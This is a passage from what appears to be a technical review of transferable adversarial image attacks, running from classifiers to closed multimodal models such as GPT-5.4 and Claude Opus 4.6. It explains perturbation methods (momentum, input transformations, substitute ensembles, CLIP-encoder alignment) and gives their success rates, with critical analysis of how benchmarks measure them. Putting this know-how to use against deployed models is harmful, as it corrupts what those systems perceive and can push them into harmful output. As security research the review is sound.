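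The researchers tested parts of this account in real image classifiers but did not measure transfer rates in them. They added a narrow layer just before the final scores and checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted how the noise would affect classes other than the original and new answers. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class. A ResNet-50 with a two-dimensional layer gave 0.80 while remaining 94.5% accurate, so the effect wasn't limited to poor classifiers. Networks trained from different random starts also developed similar arrangements, as the explanation of transfer requires.

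The effect was weak in more ordinary networks. In a vision transformer without the narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 at the lowest setting of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and reached 0.79 only when the penalty was 15 times as strong. Demontis and colleagues had recommended such penalties to make substitutes smoother, and found that they also protect targets. Stevinson and colleagues warn that the penalties may create vulnerability by crowding features into fewer dimensions. But their test measured the structure of the noise, not how easily it fooled the network, so the two results don't directly conflict.

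Stevinson and colleagues also found a case in which models did not share an arrangement of classes. They took a vision transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs, added a narrow layer and trained it further on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was close to 100%, but the order of the classes differed at random from one training run to the next. If shared arrangements are the main cause of transfer, noise should transfer poorly between these copies. Testing this prediction would directly check the theory in a real classifier.

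### Noise on the input and noise inside the network

An attacker could also add noise to a network's internal numbers, which researchers call its representation of the image. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that noise on the input can transfer to another model, but noise on the representation usually cannot.

Two networks can give the same output for every image even if one stores "fur" in its first internal number and "wheels" in its second, while the other stores them the other way round. Any change to the pixels then affects both outputs equally, but adding 1 to the first internal number raises the value for fur in one network and the value for wheels in the other.

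Suppose one network computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w holds its final weights. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the final weights Qᵀw, for any invertible matrix Q. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks compute the same function, and noise added to x affects both outputs equally. But the same noise δ added to each network's representation changes the first output by w·δ and the second by w·Qδ, and there is usually no reason for these to match.

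If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best internal noise for the first network pushes the second in the wrong direction half the time. Ignoring direction, the average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first, or 3.5% when H is 512.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which differed only in their random starting points. They searched for a single noise pattern that would make networks mistake 20 images of one class for another class. When they added the pattern to the pixels, it worked about as well or slightly less well on networks not used in the search. When they added it to an internal layer, it fooled the networks used in the search but had much less effect on the others. Noise at the first layer occasionally transferred partly, perhaps because the networks' representations have not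 yet diverged much there. The maximum change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, which is at least about eight times the usual 8/255 if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The test therefore compares pixel noise with internal-layer noise but does not measure how well invisible noise transfers.

The proof seems to conflict with the superposition study, in which noise on the input transferred only 5% of the time between networks with different internal arrangements. But Gupta and colleagues assume that the two networks give the same output for every possible input, including altered ones. Stevinson's networks gave the same output for most natural inputs but responded differently to noise because they had compressed those inputs differently. In both accounts, rotating the representation does not by itself reduce transfer. Transfer depends on whether two networks behave alike on the altered images, which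 good accuracy on ordinary images does not guarantee.

Gupta and colleagues set out to explain why altered images that make one vision-language model produce harmful text had failed to work on others. These models combine a language model with a component that converts pictures into internal numbers. The researchers argue that an image acts on the language model like internal noise, and they got such images to transfer when the models' representations were closely aligned. By this reasoning, an attack that changes only the input pixels may still depend on how the model represents the picture internally.

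### Transfer to hand-designed features

Before deep learning, developers often chose which image features a classifier used. One common choice, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), divides a greyscale image into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell point in each direction. The "gradients" here are changes in brightness between pixels, not slopes of a loss. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise computed on a neural network also fools classifiers that use these features, since summarising the edges coarsely might have filtered the noise out.

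They computed the noise on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 and tried eight versions of the edge features. With a budget of 4/255, the one-step attack reduced the conventional classifiers' accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value. It was more effective than ten steps of PGD in every comparison. Wang and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they applied noise computed on ResNet-50 to other networks.

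Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features offer no inherent protection, but part of the drop probably has another cause. They appear to have tested the classifiers on altered copies of their own training images. Classifiers often remember such images, and any disturbance can make them lose that advantage. The accuracies for the basic version of the features suggest that this happened:

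| Classifier | New images, no noise | Training images, no noise | Training images, one-step noise | Training images, PGD noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

The noise reduced the kernel machine's accuracy on training images to about its level on new ones, so the machine may have lost little more than the advantage of having trained on those images. The linear machine gives much better evidence of transfer, because it was equally accurate on new and training images without noise, yet the noise still reduced its accuracy by about a third.

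The study did not test random noise of the same strength, which would have separated the effect of transfer from simple disturbance. That test would also have helped explain the difference between the two attacks. The one-step method changes nearly every value by the full budget, while PGD can change some values by less, so the one-step noise may have done more damage simply because there was more of it. The researchers used one substitute and did not repeat the runs with different random starts.

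If the result for the linear machine holds up, it favours an explanation based on the data. The edge features come from a fixed formula and cannot depend on a neural network's internal arrangement, so the noise must have altered edges that help distinguish the classes.

### Where the explanations differ

Several of these explanations for why the two gradients agree could hold at once. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and Ilyas and colleagues allow for causes other than fragile features. But the explanations predict different results when two networks learn from the same data and arrange their features differently. Noise made for one should still fool the other if fragile features in the data cause transfer, but not if transfer requires a shared arrangement. The toy networks trained on independent inputs support the second prediction,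 but natural photographs are full of correlations, so tests on ordinary networks can rarely distinguish the two explanations.

The two explanations also differ on which wrong answer the target should give. Noise that adds fragile features of a cat should make other models answer "cat". Nearby decision boundaries explain only why the noise pushes an image across both, not why both models would choose the same wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues counted any wrong answer in their tests, so their results cannot show which class the second model tended to choose.

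Differences between architectures are a problem for any account based on data alone. Wang and colleagues' one-step noise from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 far more often than a vision transformer, although all three were ImageNet classifiers. Fragile features can explain this only if different architectures select different features from the same photographs, as the linear and quadratic classifiers did with the two centre pixels. Superposition can explain it only if the transformer arranges its features differently, which none of these studies measured. A smaller cosine between the gradients would describe the difference in fooling rates but not its cause.

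Only the work on smoothness directly addresses why more attack steps can make noise transfer less well. If noise worked purely by reversing features that all models share, ten steps should reverse them more thoroughly than one. The drop in transfer is consistent with the usual explanation that later steps tailor the noise to peculiarities of the substitute. An attacker who wants the noise to transfer therefore has to limit this tailoring.

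## Making the noise transfer more reliably

Extra attack steps can make noise less effective on models other than the substitute. In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ten steps of the iterated gradient method on ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer on 7.5% of images, compared with 11.9% for a single step. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) describes this as overfitting to the substitute, by analogy with a model that memorises its training examples.

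Averaging gradients can help, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the substitute's gradient has a part of length 1 that other models share and a perpendicular part of length 3 that is peculiar to the substitute. The cosine between the whole gradient and the shared part is 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32. If the attacker averages the gradients from 20 variations of the image, and the peculiar part points in an unrelated direction each time, the length of that part falls to 3/√20, or 0.67, and the cosine rises to 0.83. Averaging does not remove any peculiarity that stays the same in all 20 variations. Most of the methods that follow differ in what they vary.

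### How the benchmark works

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 photographs with ImageNet classes and a noise budget of 16/255. For untargeted attacks, they took ten steps of 1.6/255. They computed the noise on ResNet-50 unless a method required something else. They sent the altered images to eight ordinary models, four of them convolutional networks (including ResNet-50) and four vision transformers.

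They also sent the images to five defended models. One is a classifier hardened by adversarial training. Another uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly noised copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, are designed to remove adversarial noise from an image before classifying it.

### Averaging over steps and nearby points

The simplest remedy is momentum, which keeps a running total of the gradients from earlier steps:

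gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇L(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁))

The attacker divides each new gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so steep and shallow steps count equally, and adds the result to a running total. The factor μ sets how much of the previous total carries over. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 over three steps. The plain method raises the value twice and then lowers it. With momentum the totals are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, so the value rises all three times. Momentum averages away reversals between steps. It raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%, and on the vision transformer from 7.5% to 14.5%.

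The attacker can also average over points around the current image:

ḡ = (1/N) × Σ ∇L(f(x + ξᵢ), y)

Averaging the gradient over small random changes to the image, ξ₁ to ξ_N, smooths out bumps in the loss that are narrower than the area sampled. Variance tuning, a 2021 method, uses such an average to correct the momentum update. It fooled the transformer on 31.9% of images.

MEF, the best gradient-based method in the benchmark, fooled the transformer on 68.4% of images. It searches for the nearby points where the loss is lowest and raises the loss there, so it favours broad plateaus over sharp peaks. Two networks' losses seldom peak at exactly the same image, so noise at the top of a narrow peak in the substitute's loss may miss the target's peak altogether. A small mismatch matters less on a plateau.

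### Changing the image at every step

Another group of methods transforms the image before computing the gradient. In random resizing, the attacker shrinks the image slightly, for example from 224 to 202 pixels wide, and pads it back to full size at a random position. The attacker draws a new transformation T of this kind at each step and uses the gradient of L(f(T(x)), y) with respect to x. Details of the gradient that depend on the exact scale and position of the object tend to cancel across steps.

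Resizing the images helps most attacks that use standard substitutes, but it can lower the success rate when the substitute is a hardened model. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran a momentum attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with and without resizing and tested the noise on four other architectures. Resizing raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the substitute was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the substitute was a hardened one.

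Jiang and Chen suggest that the hardened network has little gradient noise to average away. They randomly changed each pixel value by up to 1/255 and compared the gradients before and after. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the hardened one. Resizing also shifts the gradient away from the one at the real image, and for the hardened network almost no benefit offsets this disadvantage. Jiang and Chen present this as a possible explanation, not an established one. The effect was also much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it was at most about 1.5 percentage points.

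Later methods make stronger changes to the image. Attackers mix in a little of another photograph, cut the image into blocks and shuffle or rotate them, or stretch and bend it. L2T, introduced in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), chooses the changes afresh at each step. Liang, Cao and Xiao argue in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) that most earlier changes are too local, and they add the distortions that a different camera angle would produce.

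The most successful untargeted attack in the benchmark, OPS, belongs to this group. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*. Transforming an image before passing it to a network gives the same answer as passing the original image to a different network that does the transforming itself. Each transformation therefore turns the one substitute into a slightly different model. OPS combines many such transformations with random noise and looks for a perturbation that works across them. With only ResNet-50 as the substitute, it fooled the vision transformer on 90.6% of images.

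### Disrupting features and training generators

Instead of raising the loss at the network's output, an attacker can aim at a middle layer, where different networks are more likely to hold similar features. The feature importance-aware attack first hides random parts of the image in many copies. For each copy, the attacker computes how strongly each number zₖ in the chosen layer affects the network's output, and then averages the results into a weight wₖ. The noise minimises

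Σ wₖ·zₖ(x′)

The attack weakens the features that support the correct class and strengthens those that count against it. Averaging over the masked copies removes importance that depended on a few particular pixels. The attacker changes only pixels, whereas Gupta and colleagues added noise directly to a network's internal numbers.

Results for this group vary widely. The original method fooled VGG-16 on 71.2% of images, far more than momentum alone did, but it fooled the vision transformer on only 12.6%, slightly fewer than momentum did. BFA, a later version, distinguishes features specific to the substitute from those that other models probably use, and it fooled the transformer on 52.7% of images.

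A generator is a second network, G, that takes a picture and produces noise for it in one pass. The attacker trains it to raise the average of

L(f(clip(x + G(x))), y)

over a large set of images, or to push the features of the altered images away from those of the originals. One set of weights has to produce working noise for thousands of pictures, so G cannot easily exploit an oddity of the loss around any single picture. Training is expensive, but each new image afterwards costs almost nothing.

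LTP, the strongest generator in the benchmark, fooled the transformer on 53.5% of images. The comparison with other groups is uncertain because some generators may have learned from a substitute other than ResNet-50. Several did better against VGG-16 than against ResNet-50, which would be odd for noise made on ResNet-50. GE-AdvGAN, for example, fooled VGG-16 on 90.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 68.1%.

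### Altering the substitute

The attacker controls the substitute and can change how it computes gradients without changing its predictions. ResNet-50 consists of blocks that add a correction r(z) to their input z, so a block outputs z + r(z). During backpropagation, each block multiplies the gradient by 1 + r′(z). The skip gradient method uses 1 + γ·r′(z) instead, with γ between 0 and 1. This reduces the weight of gradient paths that pass through many corrections. If γ is 0.5, a path through three corrections has an eighth of its usual weight. The method gives a modest gain over momentum alone, from 14.5% to 18.9% on the transformer.

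Retraining the substitute can improve transfer much more. In DRA, the attacker trains the network further, until its gradient for an image matches the direction in which images of that class become more or less common in the data. Following the gradient then moves a photograph of a dog towards images that are unlikely to be dogs. This should affect any accurate model, because the attack relies on a property of the data rather than the network's own peculiarities. DRA has the second-highest average in the benchmark and the best results of any untargeted attack against the hardened model (70.8%) and against randomised smoothing (85.7%).

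A little adversarial training also improves the substitute. Jiang and Chen compared ResNet-50 substitutes that differed only in the noise budget used for this training, and tested the resulting attacks on Swin-B, a vision transformer. The momentum attack succeeded on 41.2% of images with an ordinary substitute, 88.4% with one trained at a budget of 0.5/255 and 44.4% with one trained at 8/255. Earlier work that they cite attributes this peak to a trade-off in which adversarial training smooths the substitute, as Demontis and colleagues recommended, but too much of it makes the gradients less like those of an ordinary target.

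### Combining several substitutes

An attacker with K substitutes can maximise a weighted sum of their losses:

w₁·L(f₁(x′), y) + … + w_K·L(f_K(x′), y)

Another option is to average the networks' probabilities or raw scores. In each case the noise has to work on several networks at once, so it depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them.

Wang and colleagues combined the four convolutional networks and reported an average success rate of 66.8%, which includes the four substitutes themselves, each above 99%. On the other nine models, the average was 52.2%, compared with 27.7% for momentum on ResNet-50 alone. The attack still failed against the vision transformer on two thirds of the images. The four networks share traits that come from their convolutional design, and averaging over the networks does not remove those traits. OPS averaged 87.7% on the same nine models with one substitute,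 so varying the image heavily can improve transfer more than adding similar networks.

Using more substitutes also helps against closed multimodal models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that success fell to as low as 60.0% as attackers used fewer substitutes. But *TransferBench*, a benchmark for ensemble attacks, found that earlier tests were too optimistic because they did not account for how the choice of substitutes affects transfer or how the attacks perform against robust targets.

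An attacker with only one substitute can try to measure its peculiarities and subtract them. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this for models that match pictures with captions, in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. They computed noise on pictures with almost no content, such as the average of an image collection, and added it to real photographs. The noise still fooled the substitute and transferred fairly well to a related model, but much less to models of a different design. Such noise therefore mostly reflects how the substitute responds regardless of what the picture shows.

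Their attack computes a gradient r from this noise alongside the ordinary gradient g. When the two point in similar directions, it removes the overlap:

g′ = g − (g·r / ‖r‖²)·r

If g = (3, 1) and r = (1, 0), the corrected gradient is (0, 1). The correction can remove a bias that is the same at every step, which momentum would preserve. It may also remove a useful part of the gradient if the target model has the same bias.

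### What the averages contain

The table gives results for some of these attacks, excluding those that combined several substitutes. The last column leaves out ResNet-50, which supplied the gradients, because success against it is not transfer.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Reported average | Average without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 30.3% | 29% |
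| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 27.7% | 22% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 38.3% | 33% |
| Variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 52.7% | 49% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 77.5% | 76% |
| Random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 49.6% | 46% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% | 90% |
| BFA (features) | 98.4% | 94.1% | 52.7% | 71.6% | 69% |
| LTP (generator) | 99.6% | 99.8% | 53.5% | 75.1% | 73% |
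| Skip gradient | 100.0% | 73.2% | 18.9% | 46.5% | 42% |
| DRA (retrained substitute) | 94.3% | 96.8% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 86% |

Including the substitute, ResNet-50, in the average barely changes the results for the strongest attacks but makes weak ones look more effective. In the reported averages, the ten-step attack is 2.6 percentage points worse than the one-step attack, but the gap is 7 points when ResNet-50 is excluded.

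The reported rates also include the target's ordinary mistakes, which matters most for the hardened model. The plain ten-step attack scored 39.7% against it and MEF only 47.6%, although MEF was nine times as successful as the plain attack against the vision transformer. If e is the share of unaltered images that the model gets wrong, and s is the share of the others that the noise fools, the reported rate is about

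e + (1 − e)·s

The benchmark does not report e, the hardened model's error rate on unaltered images. The model comes from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), whose ImageNet classifier was 43% accurate under attack at 2/255. That classifier must be at least 43% accurate on unaltered images, so e is at most about 57% if the benchmark used that version and its photographs are about as hard to classify as the paper's test images.

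The weakest untargeted attack against the hardened model, a generator called ADA, gives a tighter estimate of e. The model misclassified 38.4% of images under this attack, and noise rarely corrects a mistake, so e is probably no higher than about 38%. If e is 38%, the real success rates were about 3% for the plain ten-step attack, 15% for MEF, 37% for OPS and 53% for DRA. The near-constant 40% would then consist almost entirely of ordinary errors, but OPS and DRA would still be a real threat.

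Two other results support this reading. Nearly all the targeted attacks had success rates between 0.0% and 0.3% on the same model, and ordinary errors almost never land on the intended class. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a separate group, tested a different hardened ResNet-50 in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, using only images that every model had first classified correctly. Noise from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the hardened one on 0.4% to 2.2% of these images, though the noise budget was only 4/255.

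Randomised smoothing seems to have a similar floor, at about 26%. The two floors together add roughly five points to every attack's average. For the plain ten-step attack, nearly half of the reported 27.7% comes from the substitute and these two defended models.

### A stricter test

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also re-tested several of the benchmark's attacks on 500 images that all the models classified correctly. They computed the noise on ResNet-50 and tested it on three newer ordinary models: ViT-B, Swin-B and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B. The table shows the average over the three.

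| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

With a quarter of the usual noise, OPS still came first but failed on six images out of seven. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that some of the success at 16/255 comes from damaging the picture rather than from exploiting weaknesses the models share. PGD rarely succeeded with the same noise limit, so large noise alone is not enough. But some attacks may use the higher limit to blur or cover the object.

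Even at 16/255, the results are well below the benchmark's. OPS fooled the vision transformer on 65.0% of images here and 90.6% in the benchmark. The transformer's ordinary mistakes cannot explain this gap, since it was wrong on only 7.5% of images in the benchmark even under the plain attack. A more likely cause is different weights for the substitute or the target. Newer published weights for ResNet-50 were trained on more varied images and are somewhat more robust, and Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers use them.

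The success rate can also depend on the software. Jiang and Chen used two code libraries to run nominally the same momentum attack on Swin-B, with the same hardened ResNet-50 as the substitute. The attack succeeded on 68.6% of images with one library and 42.2% with the other. The libraries have different defaults for the number of steps, the step size and image preparation. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the stated budget and models are the same.

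The choice of substitute can matter more than the choice of attack method. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed plain PGD noise on a hardened Swin-B, and it fooled four ordinary models on an average of 78.5% of images at 16/255. That was more than OPS achieved with ResNet-50 as the substitute, though OPS reached 95.5% with an ordinary ConvNeXt-B. An attacker with a good substitute may not need a sophisticated attack, and a benchmark that always uses ResNet-50 as the substitute can't measure this effect.

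### Targeted attacks

Making another model return one particular wrong class is much harder, even with 300 steps. L2T had the best average in the benchmark, 56.6%, which again includes the substitute. It produced the intended class on 80.5% of images with VGG-16 and on 41.5% with the vision transformer. It succeeded on 0.2% of images against the hardened model, 0.0% against randomised smoothing, and less than 3% against NRP and DiffPure. HGD was the exception among the defences, with a success rate of 86.8% for L2T.

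L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, but in Wang and colleagues' tests of targeted attacks it matched or beat Everywhere, a method built for them, on all thirteen models. L2T averaged 56.6% and Everywhere, which repeats the attack in many small regions of the image, averaged 41.3%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that methods built for targeted attacks generally do better, and they single out Everywhere. The best of these methods in any group was M3D, at 46.8%. M3D is a generator that trains against two networks and reduces the disagreement between them.

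The targeted results for OPS may contain a counting error. OPS produced the intended class on 19.7% of images with VGG-16, which has no defence, but on 45.2% with the hardened model, where no other attack exceeded 0.3%. Its rates for the other four defended models, from 36.3% to 70.0%, are also higher than for every undefended model except ResNet-50. These results could be right only if defences made targeted attacks easier. The figures look more like the share of images given any wrong class. Excluding the defended models and the substitute, OPS averaged 24% and L2T averaged 78%.

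### Weak baselines, unsaved images and computing cost

Many newer attacks do worse than older ones, and their inventors apparently did not compare the two. Wang and colleagues list 21 gradient-based methods after variance tuning, and 10 of them had lower averages than variance tuning's 52.7%. AI-FGTM, from 2022, reached 36.3%, below even plain momentum. Some developers of input-changing attacks had compared them only with gradient-based ones, which are usually weaker. The review recommends comparing attacks within the same group and then checking whether methods from different groups work together.

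Researchers also often test noise that a standard image file cannot store exactly. A program can hold a pixel value of 120.4, but an 8-bit file stores only 120 or 121. Rounding changes a value by at most half a colour step, which matters more when the budget is one or two steps than when it is 16. Compression can weaken the attack far more. In a test by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, saving images as JPEGs at 20% quality reduced PGD's success on ResNet-50 from 100% to 19.4%, with a budget of 4/255. Ordinary photographs use much milder compression, so the usual loss should be smaller. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the altered images in a standard format before testing them.

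The amount of computation an attack needs is the hardest thing to judge from published results. Ten steps of momentum take ten gradient calculations per image, while ten steps of an attack that averages over 20 copies take 200. Variance tuning also needs many gradients per step, so some of the newer methods that it beat may be better for the same amount of computation. The review recommends that researchers report this amount, but its own tables contain only success rates. Guo and colleagues say that OPS is stronger than competing attacks and needs less computation, but the benchmark cannot confirm the claim about computation. A few hundred extra gradients hardly matter to an attacker with a single valuable image. *One Attack to Fool Them All* describes an attack that takes about 245 seconds per image, or almost three days for 1,000 images.

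## Tests on closed and unknown systems

Most of the tests in the previous section transferred noise between public networks, many of them trained on the same ImageNet photographs. An attacker facing a commercial system usually knows neither its design nor its training data. Researchers can still measure how often transferred noise fools such a system by sending it altered images, but they can't inspect the system to find out why an image worked.

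### Clarifai in 2016

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran an early test of this kind on Clarifai's image classifier, described in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They did not know the classifier's model type or its training data, whereas Papernot and colleagues knew the training data in their tests on Amazon, Google and MetaMind. Clarifai also used a different list of labels from ImageNet's. Liu, Chen and colleagues did not query the service to build a substitute. Bhagoji and colleagues later used queries to attack Clarifai's filter for explicit images.

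Preliminary tests used five public ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Targeted noise computed on one network produced the intended class on another for at most 4% of images, and making the noise stronger did not help. Noise computed on four networks together produced the intended class on the fifth for 11% to 46% of images, depending on which network was left out.

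They then sent Clarifai 400 altered images, half of them targeted. Clarifai mislabeled most of the untargeted ones. The table gives the results for the targeted ones.

| Substitutes | Labels unrelated to the photograph | Labels close to the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 alone | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks together | 76% | 18% |

Clarifai's labels for a picture of rose hips, altered to be classified as "stupa" (a Buddhist monument), included "Buddha" and "temple". Clarifai's list of possible labels differed from the one the target labels came from, so the researchers had to judge which labels were close enough, and they describe their figures as subjective.

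The noise was also strong by later standards. Its root-mean-square size was about 24 of the 255 colour steps when made with VGG-16 and 31 when made with the four networks, whereas a limit of 16/255 keeps it to 16 at most. The stronger noise from the four networks may explain part of the rise from 57% to 76%. It is less likely to explain the rise from 2% to 18%, since stronger noise from a single network had not reached the intended class more often.

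### Why a public encoder can replace the target

Many commercial systems that accept pictures today are multimodal large language models, or MLLMs, which answer in free text instead of choosing from a list of classes. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divide such a model into three parts. A vision encoder f turns the picture x into lists of numbers, a projector M converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model L writes a reply to the prompt p:

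reply = L(M(f(x)), p)

The language model receives the picture only through f. If noise on a photograph of a dog makes f produce roughly the numbers it would produce for a train, the language model will probably describe a train. The attacker therefore needs only a substitute encoder that responds to the noise much as the hidden encoder does, not a copy of the language model, which is usually by far the largest part of the system.

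The usual substitute is CLIP, whose weights are public. Its developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a photograph and its caption yield similar lists of numbers. Many multimodal models use CLIP or another pretrained encoder to process pictures, as Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a second picture and looks for noise that makes the substitute's output for the original photograph resemble its output for the second picture. For an untargeted attack, the noise only has to move the output away from the one for the original photograph.

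Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack works only if the noise changes the hidden encoder's output as well as the substitute's, and if that change persists through the projector and the language model and alters the reply.

Some evidence suggests that encoders are similar enough for the first step. *One Attack to Fool Them All* compares them using centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the same pairs of pictures have similar representations in both models. Rotating a model's internal representation does not change this score, and Gupta and colleagues showed that it does not change the transfer of pixel noise either. The late layers of two CLIP encoders resembled those of two multimodal models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, with the closest match slightly before the last layer. Both multimodal models are open, however, so the encoders in closed models might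 be less similar. The comparison also used ordinary pictures, and models with similar representations of those may respond differently to noise.

Zhang and colleagues found much less agreement between encoders on which parts of a picture matter. They selected the most influential 20% of image patches for each encoder, then divided the area selected for both encoders in a pair by the area selected for at least one. Comparing SigLIP, another encoder trained on captioned pictures, with two versions of CLIP gave scores of 0.16 and 0.10. Two random selections would give about 0.11. Noise concentrated on the parts most important to one encoder may therefore fall on parts that have little influence on another.

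One attack concentrates the noise on the objects that a caption of the picture mentions. With three versions of CLIP as substitutes, this untargeted attack succeeded on 81.7% of images against GPT-5.4, 80.0% against GPT-4o and 66.8% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three earlier attacks using the same substitutes succeeded on 53% to 64% of images against GPT-5.4. The noise limit of 8/255 applied to the average over the picture, so the noise on important objects could exceed it.

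### FRA-Attack and its predecessors

Making a closed model describe a specific different picture is harder. Yuan, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (May 2026), using 1,000 pairs of photographs and target images, a noise budget of 16/255 and three versions of CLIP as substitutes. Their method, FRA-Attack, weakens the finest-grained part of the gradient, which they consider the most specific to each substitute. The table compares it with three strong earlier methods and with a version that used only one substitute.

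| Targeted attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 49.2% | 26.8% | 23.4% |
| FOA-Attack | 51.3% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 64.5% | 47.5% | 37.9% |
| FRA-Attack | 76.8% | 50.8% | 44.5% |
| FRA-Attack, one substitute | 23% | 14% | 6% |

Using three substitute models instead of one increased the success rate by a factor of three to seven. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having several substitutes.

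Four other methods, AttackVLM, AdvDiffVLM, SSA-CWA and AnyAttack, succeeded on at most one of 100 pairs against each closed model in the study. Published success rates also go out of date quickly. The title of the 2025 paper on M-Attack gave a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but the same method reached only 23.4% against GPT-5.4. The newer model may be harder to fool, but the two papers may also have used different thresholds for success.

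As a group, closed models were no harder for FRA-Attack to fool than open ones. Its success rates on six open models ranged from 28.0% for Gemma 3 27B to 87.1% for GLM-4.6V, and its rates on the closed models fell within this range. The attack did not use the open models' weights, so it treated every model as closed.

FRA-Attack's success depended heavily on the size of the noise. On 100 pairs, its average success rate on the three models in the table was 4.0% at a budget of 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. The rate at 8/255, the budget common in work on classifiers, was less than half the rate at 16/255.

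Step-by-step reasoning before the reply gave almost no protection. With reasoning on, the rates were 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 51.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 46.1% for GPT-5.4, all within three percentage points of the rates without it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the noise corrupts what the model perceives before any reasoning begins. *One Attack to Fool Them All* also reports that more reasoning is not a reliable defence and can strengthen the attack.

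### What counts as a success

A free-text reply has no class to check, so Yuan and colleagues used a language model as judge. The target model first described both the altered photograph and the intended image. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with instructions to ignore fine details, and a score above 0.5 counted as success. Under those instructions, scores between 0.5 and 0.7 mean that the two texts have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. FRA-Attack's success rates depend heavily on the threshold:

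| Similarity required | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 94.2% | 84.4% | 75.4% |
| Above 0.5 | 76.8% | 50.8% | 44.5% |
| Above 0.7 | 58.5% | 32.5% | 26.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 12.1% | 4.0% | 3.8% |

The attack often made the model describe the intended subject, but it rarely made the description nearly identical to that of the intended image. A keyword check gave similar results. GPT-4o chose up to three nouns from the description of each intended image, and the researchers looked for them in the description of the altered photograph. At least one noun appeared for 92% of images with Claude Opus 4.6 and 73% with GPT-5.4, but all of them appeared for only 28% and 20%, respectively.

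The judge does not seem to have scored failed attacks as successes on the closed models, because the four weakest methods scored almost zero there. Gemma 3 27B may be an exception. The same four methods scored 9% to 16% on it, and 4% to 10% even when the similarity had to exceed 0.9. Attacks that fail on every other model are unlikely to produce near-perfect matches on this one. Gemma may sometimes have given the same uninformative reply to both pictures, which the judge would have scored as a match.

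### Newer models

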